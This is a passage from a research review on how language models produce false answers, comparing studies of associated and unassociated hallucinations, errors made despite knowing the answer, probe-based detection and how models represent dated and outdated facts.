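The divergence is 0 if blocking changes nothing and $\ln 2$, about 0.69, if the two distributions share no tokens. The cutoff was the average divergence for the model's correct answers. False answers above the cutoff counted as associated, and the rest as unassociated.

An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know* (2025), uses the query "The name of the father of Joe Biden is". Some made-up probabilities show how the labelling works. Suppose the model gives 70% to "Hunter" (Biden's son), 20% to "Joseph" (the right answer) and 10% to "John". With attention to "Joe Biden" blocked, the model can use only the rest of the query, and it gives 10% to "Hunter", 20% to "Joseph" and 70% to "John". The average distribution $M$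 is 40%, 20% and 40%, and the divergence is 0.25. If the divergence for correct answers averages 0.20, "Hunter" is labelled an associated hallucination.

Now suppose that for Brenda Johnston's father the model gives 40% to "John", 30% to "William" and 30% to "James", and that blocking her name changes these to 50%, 30% and 20%. The divergence is only 0.008. If "John" is wrong, it is an unassociated hallucination, because the model would have given similar probabilities for anyone's father.

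LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones. Associated hallucinations therefore made up 16% of its false answers, compared with 14% for Mistral. LLaMA's share ranged from about 1% in the least-viewed group of subjects to about 29% in the most-viewed.

Inside LLaMA, the associated hallucinations resembled correct answers. The subject's vectors were about as long in both, and attention carried about as much information from the subject to the last token. In unassociated hallucinations, the vectors were about 5% shorter than for correct answers in layers 10 to 15, and attention carried much less information.

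The vectors at the last token differed too. Cheang and colleagues measured how similar these vectors were within each group of answers. In the early layers, the average cosine similarity was about 0.9 in all three groups. By layer 25 it had fallen to about 0.2 for correct answers and associated hallucinations, because each vector now contained information about a different person. It was still about 0.5 for unassociated hallucinations, because their vectors mostly reflected question wording that many of the queries shared.

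Next, Cheang and colleagues tested how well various signals separate each kind of hallucination from correct answers. They trained the probes on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 hallucinations of one kind, and tested them on 200 of each. These are the AUROCs for LLaMA:

| Signal | Unassociated vs correct | Associated vs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's vector | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
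| Probe on the subject's vector | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Subject's Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

The last row connects this work with semantic entropy. Answers that vary between samples are mostly unassociated, so this group overlaps heavily with the arbitrary errors that Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations. Associated hallucinations tend to be as stable as correct answers, and the model's confidence doesn't distinguish the two either (0.49, no better than guessing).

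Refusal training gave a similar result. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA to decline 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated hallucinations and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it had got right. On new questions, the model declined 82% of those that had led to unassociated hallucinations but only 28% of those that had led to associated ones. It therefore declined the associated group about as often as questions it had previously answered correctly (29.5%). When they trained it to decline the associated group instead, it declined only 33% of new questions from that group and 23.5% from the unassociated group.

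This is a single dissociation. One intervention sharply reduced unassociated hallucinations and had no particular effect on associated ones, but nobody found an intervention that did the reverse. The two sets of questions also weren't matched for fame or confidence, so the result is weak evidence for two mechanisms.

### How much of this is built in

Blocking attention affects associated hallucinations more, but Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that this is expected because the labels come from an attention intervention. As an independent check, they instead corrupted the vectors at the subject's tokens and the vector at the last token, layer by layer. Both changes had large effects on correct answers and associated hallucinations, and smaller effects on unassociated ones.

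The test that corrupts the subject's vectors is not fully independent of the test that blocks attention to the subject. Information can leave a token's column only through attention, so if blocking attention to the subject barely changes the output, corrupting the subject's vectors should barely change it either. Corrupting the last token is a better test because it doesn't act through the subject. But a confident prediction can change more than one already spread over many names, and most unassociated hallucinations come from predictions that are already spread out.

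Another problem is that the cutoff is the average for correct answers, so many correct answers must fall below it. In the Biden example, a false answer with a divergence of 0.19 would count as unassociated even though it depended on the subject about as much as a typical correct answer. The procedure counts a false answer as an associated hallucination only if it depends on the subject more than the average correct answer does. Associated hallucinations therefore resemble correct recall in this respect by definition, and only their resemblance in other respects is a finding.

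The most serious problem is the rarity confound from the previous section. Page views alone separate unassociated hallucinations from correct answers almost as well as the best probe (0.87 against 0.93), so the probe may mostly be detecting obscure people. Rarity might also explain the shorter subject vectors, since earlier work found that names more frequent in training produce longer vectors. In the 2025 version, unassociated subjects already had vectors 4% shorter at the first layer, where the model can have retrieved little about them.

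Page views can't separate associated hallucinations from correct answers (0.48), so fame doesn't confound this comparison. But that makes the contrast between 0.93 and 0.69 hard to interpret. Perhaps associated hallucinations are harder to detect because the model produces them by normal recall. Or perhaps any false answer is hard to detect when it's compared with true answers about equally famous people. Researchers could find out by repeating the test with only famous subjects, about whom LLaMA still produces plenty of unassociated hallucinations. If the probe still scored around 0.9, fame would not be the explanation.

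It would probably stay above chance, because Brzezinka found that familiarity was linked to errors even after accounting for popularity. But that result was for other models and a different probe, and it doesn't show how much of the 0.93 would remain.

The evidence also doesn't support the strongest version of the claim. The 2025 version's title said that language models do not really know what they don't know, and its abstract said that they do not encode truthfulness in their internal states. The published title says only that internal states "mainly" reflect recall. The weaker wording fits the results better. The last-token probe scored 0.69 on associated hallucinations (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72), so the activations for these errors do differ from those for correct answers, but not enough for the probe to separate them reliably.

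### Wrong associations by design

A better way around the circularity is to create the associations deliberately instead of inferring them from an intervention. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people with six attributes each, including a birth city, a university and an employer, and trained small models on texts about half of them. With probability $\rho$, a person's surname determined an attribute, much as a surname ending in "-kov" suggests a Russian birthplace. Otherwise, they chose the attribute at random. When $\rho$ is 0, a surname is useless for guessing. At 0.9, the model can usually guess the attributes of people it has never read about, and it will be confident even when it guesses wrong.

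Some detectors worked well at $\rho=0$, but all of them, including linear probes, became much worse as $\rho$ approached 0.9. The same happened when Wang and colleagues added the invented people to an existing model, SmolLM2-1.7B. They also trained models to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people, but the models did this less often as the association grew stronger. Models with a billion parameters did no better than those with 100 million.

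Wang and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for why confidence-based detectors fail. In their simplified setting, inputs are points on a sphere with labels of +1 or −1. In one region 99% of the labels are +1, in another 99% are −1, and elsewhere the labels are random. The best prediction is therefore $0.99 - 0.01 = 0.98$ in the first region and −0.98 in the second. They prove that, under certain conditions, if a model fits all of its training data and still generalizes well, its outputs will approach 0.98 in size throughout these two regions, including at unseen points. A detector that flags outputs whose size is below some threshold will then miss every unseen case there, unless the threshold is so high that it flags nearly everything. Such a detector would work easily on a model that only memorized its training examples, but that model could not generalize.

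They also looked for the effect in larger models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3, using factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. They couldn't set $\rho$ for these models, so they measured how often the things named in the question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. The greater this overlap, the more confident and consistent the answers were, even when they were wrong. For two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, most detectors did barely better than chance on the fifth of answers with the greatest overlap. This is only a rough substitute for the controlled experiment, but the results are consistent with it and don't depend on blocking attention.

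The invented people also show that "associated" is ambiguous. If a model guesses a stranger's birthplace from her surname, blocking attention to her name will change the answer, so the method of Cheang and colleagues would probably label the error as associated, even though the model has learned nothing about her. The researchers avoided questions about nationality partly because names give the answer away, but a surname can also hint at a father's name. Their associated group may therefore contain both mistaken recall about familiar people and guesses from the names of unfamiliar ones.

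### Whether confabulation is one category

Together, these experiments make it unlikely that confabulation has a single internal signature. On every signal Cheang and colleagues measured, an invented father for a famous person looked more like a correct answer than like an invented father for an obscure person. A detector trained on inventions about obscure people will therefore miss many inventions about famous people.

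It's less clear that there are two mechanisms. Cheang and colleagues divided the divergence, a continuous quantity, into two categories. Familiarity also seems to come in degrees, at least in some models. Using a single attention head, Galeone and colleagues separated obscure real subjects from common ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.993). Perhaps the model always combines cues from the question with whatever it retrieves about the subject, and produces an unassociated hallucination when it retrieves almost nothing. Plotting the divergences for all the false answers would help decide this. Two separate peaks would suggest two kinds of error, while a single peak would suggest one process that depends on the subject to varying degrees.

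*Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (2024) divided the same errors differently, by whether the early layers had retrieved the right answer. The answer counted as retrieved if it ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary. If the early layers hadn't retrieved it, the error was an *enrichment* hallucination. If they had, the later attention layers had failed to pick it out, and the error was an *extraction* hallucination. This division depends on what happened to the right answer, whereas Cheang and colleagues looked at where the wrong one came from. "Hunter" could be either kind, depending on whether the model had also retrieved "Joseph".

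Neither division matches the distinction between confabulation and the other kinds of falsehood. One of the four questions that Cheang and colleagues asked was about spouses. If a model names a man's former wife as his spouse, the answer is stale by the definitions used here, but their procedure would label it as associated or unassociated like any other false answer. It would probably be associated, because a former wife's name is closely tied to her husband's in the training texts.

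## Wrong answers when the model holds the right one

A model that misnames somebody's father may never have learned the right name, or may have learned it and failed to produce it. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) label an error HK+ if the model has the right answer and HK− if it doesn't. The two errors can look identical to a user, but a model that lacks the answer has to look it up or decline, while one that has it may only need a better prompt.

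### Testing whether a model has the answer

Simhi and colleagues tested what models know by questioning them, since facts can't simply be read off a model's weights. They gave Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B questions from two standard sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, each preceded by three solved examples. For each question, they took the model's most probable answer and five random samples. If the right answer never appeared, they labelled the question HK−. If it appeared all six times, they counted the fact as known. They dropped the cases in between, about 5% of the total.

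Next, they tried to make the models fail on known facts by changing the text before the question. The mildest version was an instruction to be accurate. In others, a persona such as a nervous grandmother asked for help, or a story with spelling mistakes described Bob, a weak student who only has to pass a test. The harshest began with three wrongly answered questions, such as one that gave Berlin as the capital of France.

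The wrong examples led to errors on 11% to 24% of known facts, depending on the model and question set. But the models also got 4% to 12% wrong when told to be accurate. Llama, for example, had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal but now answered "Arctic fox". The instruction may not have caused these errors, because this prompt also contained one solved example instead of three.

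By this test, ignorance is much more common than error despite knowledge. With the mildest prompt, Llama made 842 HK+ errors on TriviaQA, compared with 7,356 questions labelled HK−.

To see whether the two types differ internally, Simhi and colleagues trained linear classifiers on activations at the answer's last token to distinguish correct answers, HK+ errors and HK− errors. They used up to 1,000 of each, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. Accuracy reached 60% to 70% for the prompt with wrong examples and about 50% for the other prompts.

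Rarity may explain part of this. Questions that a model can't answer are probably about more obscure subjects, and the researchers drew their examples at random from each group without matching them for how well known the subjects were. Rarity is less of a problem when a classifier separates HK+ errors from correct answers, because the model knew the fact in both cases. A classifier trained on that comparison with the wrong-examples prompt lost only about 5 points of accuracy when tested on the story about Bob, so HK+ errors seem to have something in common across prompts.

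An extra instruction to stay factual "regardless of any issues in the text" corrected 9% to 51% of HK+ errors, but only 1% to 3% of HK− errors. This apparent single dissociation follows almost automatically from the labels, because the model answers every HK+ question correctly under another prompt and has already got every HK− question wrong six times.

### Errors made with confidence

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) found that a model is often certain of a wrong answer even when it holds the right one. They used the same knowledge test, then asked the questions after either the story about Bob or a child's request for help with a school project. They measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, its lead over the runner-up, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the cutoff where it best separated errors from correct answers.

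Between 10% and 40% of the errors were above the cutoff. Chat training made the problem worse. About 20% of errors had a probability of at least 0.5 in Mistral's base version and at least 0.9 in its chat version.

Confident errors also tended to recur on the same questions. Simhi and colleagues listed the questions that Mistral got confidently wrong under each of two prompts. Of the TriviaQA questions on either list, 28% were on both, compared with 5% for random sets of its errors. The model is therefore confidently wrong on some questions under two quite different prompts, although it answers them correctly under a third. A detector based on uncertainty will miss these errors, just as it misses many associated hallucinations.

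### What thirty answers reveal

Repeated sampling can distinguish more outcomes than the knowledge test, which has only two. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question from the base and chat versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers. They then trained probes to recognize each pattern from the activations for the model's most probable answer. The examples below come from the chat version of Mistral, and the AUROCs cover all four models.

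| Pattern in 30 answers | Example | AUROC of probe |
|---|---|---|
| Right at least half the time | "Collar" 30 times (right) | 0.81–0.88 |
| Same wrong answer at least half the time | "Caerleon" 29 times, "Blaenavon" (right) once | 0.59–0.67 |
| Right and wrong answers about equally common | "Q" (right) 15 times, "X" 15 times | 0.61–0.68 |
| More than ten different answers | 22 different authors for one novel | 0.84–0.90 |

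The probes recognized scattered guessing well but consistent errors badly. Cheang and colleagues found a similar gap between unassociated and associated hallucinations, although they sorted errors by blocking attention rather than by sampling. The difficulty with consistent errors may be specific to recalling facts, since the AUROC for these errors was between 0.69 and 0.91 on arithmetic problems and on sentences that test for gender bias.

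Orgad and colleagues also used a probe trained to detect errors to choose among the 30 answers. In the Caerleon case, where the question was which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, the probe picked the correct answer, "Blaenavon", though the model had produced it only once. Across all the questions where one wrong answer dominated but the right one appeared at least once, the most probable answer from the chat version of Mistral was right 11% of the time, compared with 15% for a random choice among the 30 and 53% for the probe's choice.

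So the activations often contain information about which answer is right that the model's own choice doesn't reflect, but the effect varies a lot. In the base version of Mistral, the probe chose the right answer for 27% of such questions, barely better than the 20% expected from random choice. Over all TriviaQA questions, using the probe raised the chat version's accuracy from 63% to 71% and slightly lowered the base version's.

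### Answers the model never gives

A probe can reject a wrong answer because the model was uncertain about it, without any information about the right one. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore defined knowledge by how well a score ranks all the candidate answers to one question:

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher than the wrong one}}{\text{all pairs of a right and a wrong answer}}$$

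The score can come from the model's output, such as the probability of each answer, or from a probe on its activations. If the probe gives a higher $K$ than any output-based score, the model has *hidden knowledge*.

One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" 1%. Pairing each of the two right candidates ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Ranking the candidates by probability ordered three pairs correctly, for a $K$ of 0.375. The researchers also asked the model whether each candidate was true, and ranking by the probability of "True" ordered five pairs correctly. The probe ordered all eight correctly.

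Gekhman and colleagues repeated this for about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with 1,000 sampled answers to each. On average, the probe's $K$ was 40% higher than that of the best output-based score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama-3-8B. In 9% of the questions, the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts, but when the researchers added it to the list, the probe ranked it above every wrong one.

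The probe was not simply choosing likely answers. In its training data, the right answer to each question was the model's most probable one and the wrong answer was a random sample, so training should, if anything, have biased the probe towards likely answers. The probe may still have learned general cues about what right answers to such questions look like, and the output-based scores had no comparable training.

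Hidden knowledge also accounts for only some of the errors. The models' most probable answers were right for 21% of the questions. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised this to 24%, and ensuring the right answer was on the list raised it to 32%. Even with the right answer on the list, the probe did not rank it first for about two-thirds of the questions.

### Two places where recall can fail

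These experiments show that recall can fail, but they don't show where in the model it fails. In early 2024, *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* had proposed that it can fail in the lower MLP layers (enrichment hallucinations) or the upper attention layers (extraction hallucinations). Extraction hallucinations made up 78% of Llama-2's errors and 70% of Pythia's, but only 33% of the older GPT-J's.

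Those shares depend on a lenient cutoff. The right answer had to rank in the top 1% of the vocabulary, which is the top 320 tokens for Llama-2, at only one layer. A common answer, such as the name of a large country, could rank that high for many subjects, so some of the errors counted as extraction errors may be cases where the model lacks the right answer.

They also tested the split causally by adding random noise to the subject's name, keeping the cases where the noise led the model to the right answer, and swapping individual activations between the noisy run and the original. The activations that mattered most were usually in the lower MLP layers at the subject for enrichment errors, and in the upper attention layers just before the answer for extraction errors. Noise failed to produce the right answer in 86% of attempts for enrichment errors and 45% for extraction errors, which fits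 the idea that the right answer is more accessible in extraction errors.

The evidence on confidence is weaker. The paper describes models as less certain when they make enrichment errors, but the reported entropies show the opposite (4.54 for enrichment and 4.76 for extraction, where higher means less certain). The researchers then trained the models to correct both steps at once. This improved accuracy but could not show whether either failure can be fixed alone.

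Later work supports the distinction between storing a fact and selecting it more than it supports these two locations. Choe and colleagues found that early attention layers matter more than MLP layers for recall in Qwen-based models, so missing information can't always be traced to the lower MLPs.

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) examines small models that lack the capacity to store all their facts. Between 78% and 84% of their errors were true facts about the right subject that answered a different question, as if a model were asked for a person's employer and gave their birthplace. In the largest of these models, the right answer had a median rank of 3 out of 4,096 when the model made an error. A shortage of storage caused these failures of selection, so the same error can involve both problems.

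The broadest recent evidence is behavioural. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as *encoded* if the model could usually supply it after reading the preceding passage from the original article. They counted it as *known* only if the model usually answered all four of their questions about it correctly. Two of the questions were reversed, for example asking which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club rather than where Oasis played its first gig.

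GPT-5 and Gemini 3, among the strongest models at the time, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25% to 33% without reasoning first. Across the study, reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had encoded but could not recall directly. The models did as well on reverse questions as on direct ones when they could choose from a list.

Calderon and colleagues found that in the strongest models, obscure facts were only a few percentage points less likely to be encoded than popular ones, but the gap in recall often exceeded 25 points. An error about an obscure subject is therefore weak evidence that the model never learned the fact. They did not look inside the models, so they could not identify which layers failed.

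### How the definition of knowing moves the line

Whether Mistral "has" the answer Blaenavon depends on the test used. It produced the name once in 30 samples. If that reflects its true rate, five random samples would all miss it about 84% of the time, and the 2024 test by Simhi and colleagues would probably label the question HK−. The question could almost never count as HK+, which requires six right answers out of six. Orgad and colleagues take the same case as a sign that the model holds the right answer, because their probe selects it. Calderon and colleagues would count the fact as encoded if a passage about the town usually led the model to the right name, even if the model rarely gave that name when asked the question alone.

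Small changes to one test affect the labels less. When Simhi and colleagues varied the number of samples, the randomness, the length of the answers and the solved examples, the labels for 1,000 questions agreed 92% to 94% of the time on average. Agreement was lowest, at about 80%, when they left out the solved examples, so the label depends on the format of the prompt for up to a fifth of the questions.

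Drawing more samples can also overstate what a model knows. When Gekhman and colleagues drew 1,000 samples per question, at least one answer was right for 44% of the questions, twice the share the models normally got right. Some of those right answers were probably lucky guesses. Calderon and colleagues' standard understates what a model knows, since a model that answers three of the four questions correctly still counts as not knowing the fact. A less demanding definition would count some of their recall failures as knowledge.

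These choices help explain why the studies disagree so much about how common ignorance is. The models and questions also differ, so we can't attribute the difference between the large share of HK− errors in small models and the near-absence of encoding failures in GPT-5 to progress alone.

### Why this cuts across the user's categories

A user who learns that an answer was invented or out of date still doesn't know whether the model had the right one. All four kinds of false answer can occur either way:

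| Kind of false answer | The model lacks the right answer | The model holds the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | It invents a father for someone it has never read about | It answers "Caerleon" but sometimes produces "Blaenavon" |
| Stale knowledge | It names Wolf because its training ended before Shapiro took office | It names Wolf although it also learned about Shapiro |
| Contradictory training data | Its texts give two birth dates for a painter, both wrong | It repeats the Great Wall legend although it also learned the correction |
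| Adversarially induced falsehood | It repeats a planted claim about a company it has never encountered | It repeats "Cape Town" although it answers "Paris" without the planted document |

The right-hand entry in the last row most closely resembles the wrong-examples prompt, where misleading text overrides an answer the model otherwise gives reliably.

If the columns differ internally, that difference can be mistaken for a difference between the rows. Suppose a researcher compares invented answers about well-known facts with outdated answers from a model that never saw the update. A probe might separate the two sets perfectly just by detecting whether the model holds the right answer. To rule this out, the researcher would have to compare invented and outdated answers within one column, using the same test of knowledge for both.

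None of these studies sorted its errors by the user's categories, so we don't know how each kind divides between the columns. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that don't change over time, so their results exclude stale answers. Gekhman and colleagues' questions about spouses could include some, but the researchers didn't separate them from other wrong names.

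## Stale knowledge

Years of news in a model's training data contain several answers to the question of who governs Pennsylvania, each correct for a different period. The three-step account of recall links a subject and a relation to a single attribute, so it doesn't cover how a model chooses between successive holders of an office, which is where an explanation of stale answers has to start.

### How a year selects an answer

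Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, looked for the parts of Llama-2-7B-Chat that matter when a prompt names a year, as in a question about who was president of South Korea in 2009. They compared these with the parts that matter for facts that never change, such as how many sides a triangle has. They found two attention heads, in layers 15 and 18, that mattered for almost all of the dated facts and none of the unchanging ones, and called them *temporal heads*.

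Switching both heads off lowered the average probability of the right answer from 29.7% to 25.6% for dated facts, but only from 61.8% to 61.7% for unchanging ones. The model then more often named somebody who had held the office in a different year. In Phi-3-mini, a smaller model from Microsoft, switching off a single head lowered the probability for dated facts from 35.4% to 26.0%. The heads also respond to indirect dates, such as "the year Athens hosted the Summer Olympics", though more weakly.

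Other parts of the model must contribute much of the recall, since Llama-2 kept most of its probability on the right answer without these heads. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, found two routes by which a year affects the answer. They studied four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using pairs of prompts that differ only in the year. For example, "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" should lead to Real Madrid, and changing the year to 2020 should lead to Juventus.

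On the first route, information about the year moves to the tokens of the subject's name in the early and middle layers. Niwa and colleagues copied the vector at the end of the name from one prompt into another with a different year. The answer for the first prompt's year became more likely, the answer for the second prompt's year became less likely, and the probabilities of answers for other years barely changed. On the second route, information about the year moves directly to the last token of the prompt, and MLP layers near the top use it to make one answer more likely.

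The effects of the two routes roughly add up, but each route's share depends on the relation. The first route supplied 64% to 75% of the combined effect for questions about which office a person held, and 20% to 46% for questions about sports teams. So the model can answer two dated questions correctly while relying on the two routes in noticeably different proportions.

Models' knowledge of dates is also patchy. In *Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models on 2,003 past facts. For example, they checked whether a model found "Barack Obama" a more likely answer when asked about the US president in 2011 than in 1998. The best model preferred the right period in 83% of comparisons, but the most consistent model got every comparison right for only 6% of the facts.

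These experiments use years that the training data covers. A model with a September 2022 cutoff was not trained on anything written in 2024, so if someone asks who governs Pennsylvania in 2024, it must name an earlier governor, guess or decline. Its choice may depend on which year it treats as the present. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) estimated this year from verb tenses. They gave models openings such as "In 1960 there" and found the first year for which "is", "are" or "will" was more likely to follow than "was" or "were". Across 13 models without chat training, that year differed from the training cutoff by about 10 months on average.

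Stating a different current year in the prompt changed chat models' answers about what year it was in 94.6% of 351 attempts, but changed the year implied by their verb tenses in only 1.7%. A chatbot can therefore give the current year correctly while its verb tenses still place the present near its training cutoff. Its answers about who holds office might also reflect that earlier time, but this is a guess. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried to infer the year a model treats as current from factual questions instead of verbs, but got no clear result.

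### Signals of age and changeability

A record of when it learned a fact would help a model recognize that its answer might be out of date. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) looked for such a record. They split 16,000 famous people into six groups and trained Llama-3.2-1B on facts about one group after another. They replaced each name with a meaningless string so that the model couldn't use what it already knew.

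A linear probe could distinguish people in the first group from people in the last with over 90% accuracy, including people it hadn't been trained on. The average activations of the six groups, projected onto a suitable plane, fell on a nearly straight line in the order of training. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model on one of the groups again, that group moved to the "most recent" end of the line. After 30 more passes through all the data in mixed order, the probe was still about 63% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

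Matching the two groups on statistics such as confidence and activation size made little difference at most token positions, which suggests that the probe wasn't simply detecting those. But training longer on a group also pushed that group toward the recent end of the direction, so the direction doesn't only reflect when the model was trained on each group. The line that separates people who appeared in training from people who didn't also puts the six groups in the right order, so the signal may be closely related to familiarity.

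A signal of staleness would have to track when the model learned a particular fact. Pennsylvania appears in texts from every year, so a record of when the model last read about Pennsylvania would not show whether its governor has changed. In a separate test, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model in two stages on different questions about the same people. A probe could identify which stage a question came from with only about 60% accuracy, and mixed training removed even this weak signal. The models were also small and trained on artificial data in a strict order, whereas developers usually shuffle the texts in the main part of training.

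Models also carry information about which facts tend to change. In *MuLan*, Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024) collected 35 relations, some changeable (such as a player's team) and some fixed (such as a person's birthplace). Probes trained on some relations and tested on others told changeable facts from fixed ones with 74% to 89% accuracy, depending on the model and the comparison. A classifier given only the words of the question templates reached 60% to 64%. Differences in how often the subjects appear in Wikipedia couldn't explain the result. A researcher who trains a probe to detect facts that have changed therefore has to check that it isn't just detecting the kinds of facts that usually change.

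### What Elbadry and colleagues counted as stale

*The Geometry of Forgetting* is the most direct attempt so far to separate stale answers from confabulations inside a model. Elbadry and colleagues asked six chat models 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts. The models had 2 to 9 billion parameters and training cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024. Each question asked who headed a government, coached a team, chaired an organization or owned a company in a specific year from 2010 to 2026.

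They sorted the answers by who the model named and by whether the right answer had changed since the model's cutoff, which they call *drift*. The table gives the counts for Llama-2 under the rules in their appendix.

| Label | Drift? | What the model answered | Llama-2's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | The right holder | 279 |
| Anachronism | No | Someone who had left before the cutoff | 130 |
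| Stable-confab | No | Any other wrong answer | 1,611 |
| Stale-recall | Yes | Someone who had left before the cutoff | 190 |
| Obsolete-current | Yes | The holder at the cutoff | 165 |
| Confabulation | Yes | Nobody on the list of holders | 864 |

The name "stale-recall" is misleading because it refers to answers that were already out of date when the model's training data ended. For example, when asked who coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, Llama-2 answered Tuchel, who had left the club before the cutoff. Ordinary stale answers, such as Tom Wolf, were correct at the cutoff but became false later, and these are labelled "obsolete-current".

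The line between these two groups is less reliable because the cutoff is blurry. According to *LLMLagBench* (2025), a benchmark for finding where a model's knowledge ends, models often have several partial cutoffs from different phases of training. If a club replaced its coach a month before the official cutoff, most of the training texts would still name the old one. Llama-2 might then name the old coach for the same reason it names Wolf, but the answer would count as stale-recall.

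The paper also uses two definitions of drift. The formal definition compares the holder at the cutoff with the holder in April 2026, regardless of the year in the question. The appendix counts a question as drifted if the correct holder for the question's year took office after the cutoff, so questions about later years are more likely to count as drifted.

### What the probes found

Elbadry and colleagues trained one set of linear probes to detect drift and another to separate stale-recall answers from confabulations. Both sets read the residual stream at the first meaningful token of the model's answer. The researchers tested the probes on facts held out of training and chose the best layer for each model.

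| Model | AUROC for drift | AUROC for stale-recall vs confabulation | Stale-recall answers | Obsolete-current answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.951 | 0.965 | 190 | 165 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.929 | 0.990 | 58 | 46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.932 | 0.987 | 76 | 81 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.854 | 0.889 | 18 | 19 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.825 | 0.939 | 71 | 56 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.844 | 0.995 | 41 | 29 |

The second column of scores is weaker evidence than it looks that stale answers and confabulations differ internally. It covers answers like Tuchel but not answers like Wolf, and Elbadry and colleagues report no probe that compares Wolf-type answers with confabulations. The models other than Llama-2 also gave few stale-recall answers. Qwen gave 18, and a fifth of the facts went into the test set, so its score probably depends on about four of them. The score's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.76 to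 0.98.

Fame could also produce much of this separation, since a model has probably memorized more past coaches of Paris Saint-Germain than of NK Lokomotiva. *The Geometry of Forgetting* doesn't match the two groups for fame or relation.

### What a drift probe could be reading

The drift scores come from a probe that predicts changes after the training data ended with an AUROC of 0.95, so the probe must be using information that was available beforehand. It may be using how long the holder had served. For example, Wolf's second term was due to end in January 2023, and texts from before the cutoff would have mentioned that he couldn't run again.

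A probe might score well using only the relation and the year. In a made-up example, 90 of 100 questions about coaches have drifted, compared with 20 of 100 about company owners. A probe that detects only the relation, scoring every coach question 1 and every owner question 0, gets an AUROC of 0.85. Adding the number of years since the cutoff would probably help, because more holders leave as time passes. Elbadry and colleagues don't report how well relation and year alone predict drift, or how well their probe does within a single relation.

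When they used all the questions, the AUROCs were between 0.94 and 0.98, partly because drift can only affect questions about years after the cutoff, and the probe could use the year in the prompt. To remove the easiest cue, they trained and tested the probes only on years after the cutoff, which lowered the AUROCs by 0.07 on average and changed the best layer in five of the six models. The year could still help the probes, because a question about 2026 is more likely to have drifted than one about 2024, at least under the appendix's rule.

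Another control used the anachronisms, which also name a past holder but answer questions whose right answer hasn't changed since the cutoff. On the probe's scale, where zero is the dividing line, anachronisms averaged between −5.7 and −2.1 and stale-recall answers between +1.0 and +4.1. So the probe must be detecting more than the fact that the model named a past holder. It could still be detecting relation and year, which differ between drifted and undrifted questions whatever the model answers.

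The best control compares models with different cutoffs. Llama-2's training data end before Shapiro took office and Mistral's end after, so the same question should count as drift for Llama-2 but not for Mistral. Elbadry and colleagues collected facts that had changed between two models' cutoffs and scored the same prompts with each model's probe. Across 12 pairs of models, the earlier model's probe gave the higher score in 97.5% to 99.8% of comparisons. Because the questions were identical, they conclude that the probe's score reflects the particular model's knowledge.

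The result rules out a probe that depends only on fixed features of the question, such as the fame of the club. But each model has its own probe, trained on labels that depend on that model's cutoff, so the training pushes Llama-2's probe toward a high score on these questions and Mistral's toward a low one. Two probes that use only the relation and the year could learn to produce this difference. Some of the comparisons also used up to 985 prompts, but a fifth of the 3,511 questions is only about 700, so the probes had probably trained on some of the facts.

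Simply adding questions about facts that did not change between the two cutoffs would make the test much stronger. If Llama-2's probe gave higher scores than Mistral's on those too, the original result would mostly reflect how each probe was trained. If the gap disappeared, that would be strong evidence that the probes respond to what each model has learned.

### Is drift independent of error and uncertainty?

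The central claim of *The Geometry of Forgetting* is that drift has its own direction in activation space, separate from the directions for correctness and uncertainty. Elbadry and colleagues support it with five tests:

- The drift probe's weights were nearly at right angles to those of the other two probes, with cosines of at most 0.14 in size.
- Its scores correlated only weakly with theirs (at most 0.20 in size).
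- Deleting the directions for correctness and uncertainty changed its AUROC by at most 0.001 after retraining.
- Deleting ten correctness directions or ten uncertainty directions changed it by less than 0.013.
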